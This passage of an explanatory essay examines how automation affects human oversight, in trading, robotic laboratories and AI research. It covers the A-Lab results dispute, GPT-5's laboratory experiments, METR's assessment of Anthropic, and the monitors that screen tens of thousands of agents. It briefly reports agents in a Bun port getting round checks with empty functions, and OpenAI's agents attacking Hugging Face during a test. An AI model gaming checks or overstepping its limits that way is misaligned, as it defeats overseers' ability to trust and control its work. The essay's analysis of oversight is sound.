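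*Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (Gensler, 2010) described other automatic limits on futures exchanges: price bands, maximum order sizes and protection for stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. In effect, the exchanges had moved human judgement to an earlier point, when there was no time pressure.

Knight is evidence for using automatic stops rather than relying on people to watch. Senior staff were looking at the right account at the right time, and it did not help them. The router had only one job, but it could send an unlimited number of orders while doing it, so its narrow purpose gave no protection. Only a limit enforced by a separate part of the system, such as a check comparing orders going in with orders coming out, would have kept the loss small. At the average rate of loss, an automatic stop within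 five seconds would have kept it under $1 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces, supported by regulation, to be the main thing keeping people in control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes. Knight is an awkward example for this view. The firm had every financial reason to control its router, and since July 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to have such controls. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that they met the rule, but the review did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and the firm responded by fixing that system.

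### Where agents differ from trading programs

An exchange can pause trading automatically because it can express the danger as a number, such as a price, a position or a count of orders, and has years of prices to help it choose a threshold. Some risks from agents can be limited in the same way. Epoch's test on the Erdős problems ended each attempt after $300 or 72 hours, and a company can cap an agent's spending or the number of files it may delete. But an agent can do serious harm with one cheap, quick and permitted action, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong person, and no counter would show anything unusual.

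Knight's error repeated millions of times, which also made it easy to detect in principle. Suppose a reviewer looks at one action in ten, chosen at random. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the reviewer has an 88% chance of seeing at least one instance. If it makes the mistake only once, the chance is 10%. Sampling and monitoring therefore work well for repeated faults like Knight's but poorly for a single bad action, where approval in advance may be the only human check that works.

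People could approve only the actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built, and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. People would then have about one action in 125 to approve, and could take the time to read each one properly. But Claude made these classifications from limited context, and a company would need to make them reliably before each action. Human oversight also appeared to be weaker on harder tasks. People had some apparent involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic thinks even these figures are too high.

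A trading program also has to send its orders through an exchange, which can stop everyone's trading with a single pause. A general agent may work through e-mail, a web browser, a company's database and other agents, and the company that runs it controls only some of these. Giving an agent no more access than it needs can substitute for the exchange's control, but a general agent is useful because nobody has to list in advance everything the job will require. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end will be a constant temptation, but they expect the resulting loss of control to deter companies. Anthropic's users instead gave AI more control as they gained experience, though mostly in software, where they could test the result and undo it.

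Stopping can do harm as well. A halted exchange is fairly safe because nobody is trading, although a broker that halts still owns whatever it has bought. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave them in a worse condition than if it had carried on. Someone then has to take over a job they did not start, which is the position Bainbridge described.

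Power Peg had no goal that a stop would block. An agent working towards a goal may get round a check in a way its designers overlooked, as the agents in the Bun port did with their empty functions. A threshold for an agent therefore has to work even when the agent takes it into account in choosing its actions. The market cases provide no evidence about that, because neither the fund's program nor Knight's router could change its behaviour in response to a limit.

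## Robotic laboratories: experiments chosen by machine

In a robotic laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next. Machines in a market can act faster than the people watching them, but in a laboratory the slowest part is often the chemical reaction or cell culture itself.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a very small system of this kind, which mixes dyes until the mixture absorbs light the same way as a target. Software chooses the amounts, a robot dispenses them, an instrument measures the mixture's absorption, and the software uses the difference from the target to choose the next mixture. The system completed this cycle 48 times in each of six runs without human intervention. The runs took just over 24 hours altogether, or about five minutes per mixture.

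Larger laboratories still need people for several jobs. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials overnight. When a rack jams or a powder runs out, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). The staff once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. People also set the direction of the research. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that people prescribe the tools, and that a few demonstrations are not enough to show how often rare accidents happen.

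*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks chemistry systems by autonomy. A system ranks lower if a person must approve every routine experiment, but monitoring and an emergency stop do not necessarily lower its rank.

### Adam and the A-Lab

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries this way. King and Adam's other builders reported the discoveries in 2009. Adam studied what the genes of baker's yeast do. It stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, each with a probability, and picked experiments whose results would help tell them apart. Its robots ran the experiments, and Adam then revised the probabilities. A successor, Eve, searched for drugs and relied more on trial and measurement than on explicit hypotheses. King sees Eve as the model for today's self-driving laboratories.

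The A-Lab is the most disputed of these. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so software could estimate from the pattern how much of the target had formed. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm chose a new recipe.

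The original paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the results, including two compounds that people had helped to make, and concluded that none was new (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024).

Their main objection concerns disorder. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of position at random. The calculations behind the A-Lab's list cannot easily represent disorder, so they give each element its own positions. The computed compound looks new, but the laboratory may produce the familiar disordered one. Leeman and colleagues thought this probably explained two thirds of the claimed successes. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds fitted the X-ray pattern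 better than the target did.

They also criticised how the A-Lab tested its results. Software that checks only whether a pattern fits the target will often find a match. A chemist trying to combine three elements would also check whether the pattern could come from compounds of any two of them, or from leftover starting material.

Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* explains that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily to science. The Berkeley team removed one compound that had been in the software's training data, checked the other 40 successes by hand and confirmed 36. The X-ray evidence for the remaining four was inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which accounts for some of the gap between the two teams. But it no longer supports the claim that mattered most to outsiders, that a machine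 had discovered dozens of unknown materials. The original figure still circulates, for example in the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

A mathematician can rely on Lean's kernel to reject a bad proof. The A-Lab had no equivalent, because the software that judged its products could make mistakes. The lab stopped working on a compound once the software reported that the target made up most of the product, so a false success ended the search. Running experiments faster would only have produced more false successes.

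### GPT-5 in a commercial laboratory

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs a robotic laboratory in Boston that customers can operate remotely. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's language model GPT-5 chose experiments there over six months. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. Biologists do this by breaking open bacteria and mixing the extract with salts, amino acids, sources of energy and DNA that encodes the protein. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture makes.

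GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus reference samples. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots filled the plates, usually left them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. The table shows what people changed during the experiments.

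| Round | Plates | What people did during or just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Changed some ingredient solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | Changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, fuller data and the paper that held the record |
| 5 | 62 | Kept much the same set-up |
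| 6 | 128 | Selected designs with a scoring guide that experts had written |

The six rounds tested 29,527 different mixtures. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University had reported, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

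GPT-5 should not get all the credit for the lower cost. In Jewett's recipe, the extract and the DNA account for over 90% of the cost, and the Boston procedure fixed the standard amount of both. It used 25% extract instead of Jewett's 30%, and a little over half as much DNA, which left GPT-5 to vary the cheaper ingredients. By the published figures, these smaller amounts alone would have cut Jewett's cost to about $560 a gram, roughly half of the improvement, if the mixture had still made as much protein. It probably would have made less, though, and GPT-5 found combinations that made more.

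The two costs also come from different laboratories. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from Jewett's paper and measured the $422 in small tubes that people filled by hand. They did not have biologists or a standard statistical method choose mixtures for the same robots, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 chose better than either. The largest jump came in the fourth round, after people had improved the materials and given GPT-5 more information, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

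GPT-5's notes show some evidence of good judgement. Before it had seen Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing the most expensive building blocks with cheaper ones, as Jewett's team had done. It also suggested enzymes that might help, but most were not for sale. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to make room for more ingredients by reducing a required one. In the other, a unit conversion mistake filled every well with only two sugars.

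OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that people still had to improve procedures and handle ingredients, and that the result covers one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

### What sets the pace

Suppose a cycle takes 20 hours of incubation and measurement, followed by 4 hours in which a person reads the results and decides what to do next. Removing the person shortens the cycle from 24 hours to 20, so the speed-up formula gives a gain of only 1.2. The gain is larger if the person takes weekends off. A person who starts an experiment at 1 p.m. each weekday and starts studying the result at 9 the next morning completes five cycles a week, because the result of Friday's experiment waits until Monday. A machine that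 never stopped would complete 8.4, or about 1.7 times as many.

The same four hours would matter much more if experiments were quick. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS, a system that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny droplets, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, one every six minutes. If a person had spent four hours on each decision, the work would have taken about 41 times as long. Removing human decisions therefore speeds up fast chemistry far more than slow biology, where it saves little time.

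Where experiments are slow, laboratories can run many at once. Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026), in *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist*, built a robot that moves between instruments and matches human chemists on the yield and purity of its products. They estimate that it could produce up to 12 times a chemist's weekly output if it worked around the clock with several reactors. This gain comes from longer hours and more equipment, not from choosing better experiments. At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents design and run DNA experiments from a typed request. It gained a factor of 3.2 by running procedures at the same time, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). People only restock its supplies and service the machines.

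GPT-5's project depended on running experiments in parallel, because its mixtures, at 20 hours each, would have taken about 67 years one at a time. But software cannot use the result of one experiment to choose another that is already under way. A thousand mixtures tested in one round may therefore yield less information than the same number tested over ten rounds, though the ten rounds take at least ten times as long.

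The last three rounds took two months, but their three 20-hour incubations account for only two and a half days of that. Most of the remaining time presumably went on making extract, running the plates in batches and repeating the best mixtures by hand. Other users shared the machines, and at busy times plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. More machines and better supply could therefore have made the work much faster before incubation time became the limit.

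### Better choices and simulation

People who doubt that AI can greatly speed up science often argue that the physical world will limit it however well it reasons. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that experiments cost far more than generating text and that their results are noisy. Others reply that better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed, because a good choice of experiment or a simulation can replace many trials.

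Several results support the reply. In the dye experiments, a language model matched the target in fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that estimates how the result depends on the recipe and uses that estimate to pick the next trial. However, mixing dyes is an easy problem, and there were only six runs. The A-Lab is a more useful example. It kept a record of the reactions it had seen, and when a new mixture turned into intermediate compounds already in that record, the software could predict the rest of the reaction and skip the later tests. This cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80% for some targets.

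The A-Lab tried 353 recipes for the 57 compounds in the corrected count, and only 30% of the recipes worked. Software that always knew the best recipe would have needed at most 57 attempts, about a sixth as many. That sixfold reduction is much larger than the factor of 1.2 or 1.7 from removing a person's decision time, but it is a limit as long as someone wants to see each compound made.

Of the 17 compounds the A-Lab could not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow under its conditions. The researchers made two more compounds by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Any chemist knows these methods, but the A-Lab's algorithm could not choose them. People did better here because they had more options than the machine. Adding a regrinding step would remove that advantage, which better reasoning could not have done without the extra equipment.

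Simulation has a similar gap. Calculations saved the A-Lab from trying thousands of unpromising compounds, but they probably misjudged which compounds were stable in three of its failures. They also left out the disorder that Leeman and colleagues found so important. More computing power would help with some of these errors, but researchers learn which errors matter by making the material. GPT-5's project also depended on measurement. Its first round relied on what the model had learned in training, and every later round found a cheaper mixture, though people's improvements to the materials contributed to the savings.

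The physical world limits the pace of experiments, but existing laboratories are a long way from that limit. For now, software can propose more experiments than laboratories can run. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about how yeast uses 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers had the robots test only the hypotheses about five of those amino acids.

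## AI research: systems that help build their successors

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs. A researcher changes the code that trains a model, runs it and measures the result, without handling physical materials. A closed loop should therefore be easier to build here than in a chemistry laboratory, and the main limits on its pace are people and computing power.

AI research is the case that matters most to the dispute. Software that chooses better yeast experiments speeds up research on yeast, but software that improves AI also improves the systems that will do the next round of improving. If people were no longer needed in that process, their reading and judging would no longer limit progress in AI or, through it, in the other work AI does. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme version of this process. Developers now speak of recursive self-improvement,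 which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They say that Anthropic has not reached this point and may never reach it, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude. The count misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated, so people typed less than 20%. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

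In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, for the same reason that extra commits elsewhere produced few extra releases. In March the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in a risk report, provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

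Writing code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The table combines the definitions in Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* with the shares for August 2026.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
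|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, tests a solution and deploys it without people | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings, and a model might overrate or underrate AI's contribution. A person still supervises the work at AL4, so the 26% does not measure how much of the research runs without human supervision.

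In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

All these numbers come from companies that chose what to measure and when to publish it. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop organised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warned in January that evidence on this subject depends on patchy voluntary disclosure. They also thought it would be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

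### From share to speed

AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole much faster. If the 26% of work that Claude leads became instant and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast, by the speed-up formula (1 / 0.74).

The larger gain may come from work that people and AI do together. Suppose that the 26% takes no time, that the under-10% with little AI involvement is rounded up to 10% and takes as long as before, and that the remaining 64% goes 1.6 times as fast. The whole then runs twice as fast. If shares of work are also shares of time, which nobody has established, research could double in speed while people remain involved in nearly all of it.

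Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR saw the private report and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's main indicators.

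The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little in practice, but Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds, and its risk report treated a doubling as significant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

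### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, is the best outside evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

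The public version of METR's report centres on AECI and other estimates. AECI is Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR used it to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before October 2025 and since then.

| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
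| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two more of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal.

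A faster pace does not by itself show that AI was responsible. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025.

How people used the AI matters more to the dispute than the exact percentage. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting them and much less from AI contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Most of the evidence for a doubling therefore supports the tool view, with a person still in charge of each line of work. However, people who hold that view had mostly expected slower gains.

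Public models alone do not clearly show the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about METR's findings, thezvi admits that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady rate with a single jump at Mythos. METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic had not released, which were trained between July and October according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider who tracks only public models may therefore notice an acceleration months after it starts.

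Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The company was then preparing to go public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors may welcome news of fast progress, which is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's cooperation, though METR reached its conclusions independently.

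### What the staff's estimates imply

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR finds such reports hard to interpret.

Suppose the staff's estimate of their productivity is right and research as a whole goes twice as fast. By the speed-up formula, the work that AI accelerates then made up about 55% of the old process. The other 45%, which would include waiting for training runs to finish, goes no faster than before, so even infinitely productive staff could make research only 2.2 times as fast as it was. If staff exaggerate and are really three times as productive, but research still goes twice as fast, the accelerated work made up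 75% of the old process and the limit is 4 times the original speed. Contrary to what one might expect, the lower estimate leaves more room for further acceleration.

The calculation treats growth in benchmark scores as if it were the speed of a fixed sequence of steps, so neither limit is a forecast. METR looked for bottlenecks more directly and found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power, for training or for experiments, would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

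### Who chooses the next experiment

AI systems do best at tasks where success is already defined. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code left a lot to improve, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean a real training run would go 52 times faster. The comparison with the person is still fair because both had the same task.

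Anthropic also tried a more open problem in April. If people one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are, they will need to know how well a weaker supervisor can train a stronger student. Researchers study this by using the answers of a weak model to train a strong one. The lowest score to expect is the weak model's own, and the highest is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The result is the share of that gap which a method recovers:

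share recovered = (score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

In roughly a week, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the best possible score. Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the weak model scored 60% and the best possible score was 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and ran the tests themselves, and they shared findings with one another.

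This comes close to a closed loop, and AI clearly beat the people who tried the same problem. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents could also use the score to check their progress after every experiment, much as an AI can use a proof assistant to check whether a step is valid, but most research questions have no such score.

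The results look worse when people judge the work without a preset score. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project run by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues. They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do in practice, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and to grade by machine. CRUX therefore gives agents long, messy jobs and studies the records afterwards. In its first case, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. The programming took 45 minutes and accounted for $25 of that cost.

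The second study, in July 2026, used two unpublished research questions in machine learning. Agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and people who have already worked on a question may be hard to satisfy. Still, the outcome fits the view of Anthropic's own staff that people's remaining advantage is research taste, a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

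Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher chose a direction that turned out badly. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

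Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a fairly ordinary suggestion could beat the researcher's choice. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in ten, Mythos Preview would therefore do better than they did at about 24% of all decisions. A team could gain a lot from that if the researcher could tell which suggestions to accept, a problem chess players also had with their engines.

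Anthropic doubts that AI's lack of research taste will slow progress for long. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. The company adds that AI may eventually acquire taste, just as it learned to explain jokes.

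In passages of their 2025 essay quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI researchers herd around popular ideas and that the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If so, a large increase in competent incremental research could entrench the current approach. The AI Futures Project agrees that this might happen, but says that conformity is a risk in any field and that AI research appears to be moving very fast.

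### When the loop sustains itself

Faster research does not necessarily lead to ever faster research, because later discoveries tend to be harder. Suppose that each round of improvement makes research u times faster, and that the next improvement of the same size takes d times as much research. Then

time for next round = time for last round × d / u

If u is larger than d, each round is shorter than the one before, even without outside help. For example, if the first round takes 12 months, u is 1.5 and d is 1.25, the next three rounds take 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months. If the two values are swapped, those rounds take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, so progress slows even though the AI gets better at research each time.

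Limited computing power can stall even the faster loop. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, half spent thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments, and better AI speeds up only the thinking and coding. If the experiments need 1.25 times as much computing each round and the company buys no more computers, the next two rounds take 12.5 and 13.5 months instead of getting shorter.

This is the most pessimistic case, because better methods also let a company learn the same thing from smaller experiments and run more agents on the same machines. Buying more computers would help too, but then progress would depend at least partly on money and chip factories. Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about how far better ideas can replace extra computing power. Favaro and Clark assume that the pace of a fully automated laboratory would depend only on the supply of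 computing power and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

A single doubling of research speed, like the one METR reports, can happen in a loop that is speeding up or in one that is running down. The computing power Anthropic used for training also kept growing, even if that growth did not speed up. METR takes the absence of visible bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns as a sign of significant risk that the acceleration will itself accelerate. That warning is reasonable, but a year of data from one developer cannot show whether u is larger than d.

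### Forecasts

In 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make most arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation in AI development to increase gradually, as it had for years, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project replied that its model contains no such moment either, and that growth can be gradual at every point and still be exponential.

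Progress since then has been closer to the faster forecasts. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The post also puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, and argues that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. By its own account, the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

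Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of the year. These dates depend heavily on the curve used. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would have passed 50% in October 2026. Both extrapolations assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, although none of Anthropic's work is at AL5 yet and the rejected CRUX results suggest that AL5 is the hard part.

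Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress flattens, either because judgement does not improve with scale or because there are too few chips and too little electricity. The company thinks this is unlikely and has seen no sign of slowing in its own data. In the second, AI automates most of the work while people still choose directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark believe Anthropic is heading for this future and expect bottlenecks in it. They report two already at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it or pursue all the ideas it helps them produce. In the third, AI builds its successors by itself.

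### Supervising 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Having people spend 20 seconds approving each one would have taken about 35,000 full-time staff.

Instead, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automatic review. People see roughly the 50 most serious. Since no person approves each action, oversight depends on how well the monitors choose those 50. Anthropic published no figure for the harmful actions the monitors miss, and it probably can't know one.

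The company also said that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power for the part that AI carried out. Anthropic calls this an imperfect measure, because safety research often depends more on people's time than on computing power.

A speed mismatch in AI research would be worse than one in a share market, because each system helps to build the next. Favaro and Clark worry that the rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound over successive generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. But they also think capable, well-behaved models might find safety methods that people have missed, and say they are least certain about this part of the future.

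### Pacing development

Many of the people who build these systems want a way to slow down. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), the letter warns that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". At publication, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Clark later wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 people had signed, including staff from the start-ups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence.

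Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. He urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that safety measures could catch up, and called for government regulation. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the companies that supported a slowdown.

The letter and the essay leave open what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from that research into spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. This rule would not slow research until a threshold was crossed, but someone would have to decide when a company had crossed one. METR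 and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether a far less consequential line was crossed in July.

Opponents give different reasons. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

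Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay makes a more substantial argument. They hold that AI causes most of its benefits and harms when people deploy it, so how fast researchers improve its methods is not directly relevant to its effects. On this view, faster research is little cause for alarm as long as hospitals, courts and companies adopt its products cautiously. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that AI companies are among them. These companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their newest models first. The attack on Hugging Face supports this reply, since the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had bought the system.

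Favaro and Clark accept part of the argument about deployment. They write that even with full recursive self-improvement, nobody could learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or hold an election earlier than the constitution allows. The slowest steps would therefore limit how quickly most people's lives changed, however fast AI research moved.

A slowdown can also backfire if only the more careful developers join it. Anthropic thinks a company that paused alone would just hand the lead to someone else. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. It considers this harder than arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a company that cheated could take the lead. METR's assessment took 11 weeks with Anthropic's cooperation, and the company still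 withheld most of the key evidence from the public for fear of helping its rivals. An inspector checking that developers had slowed down would need to see that kind of evidence at companies with far less reason to cooperate.
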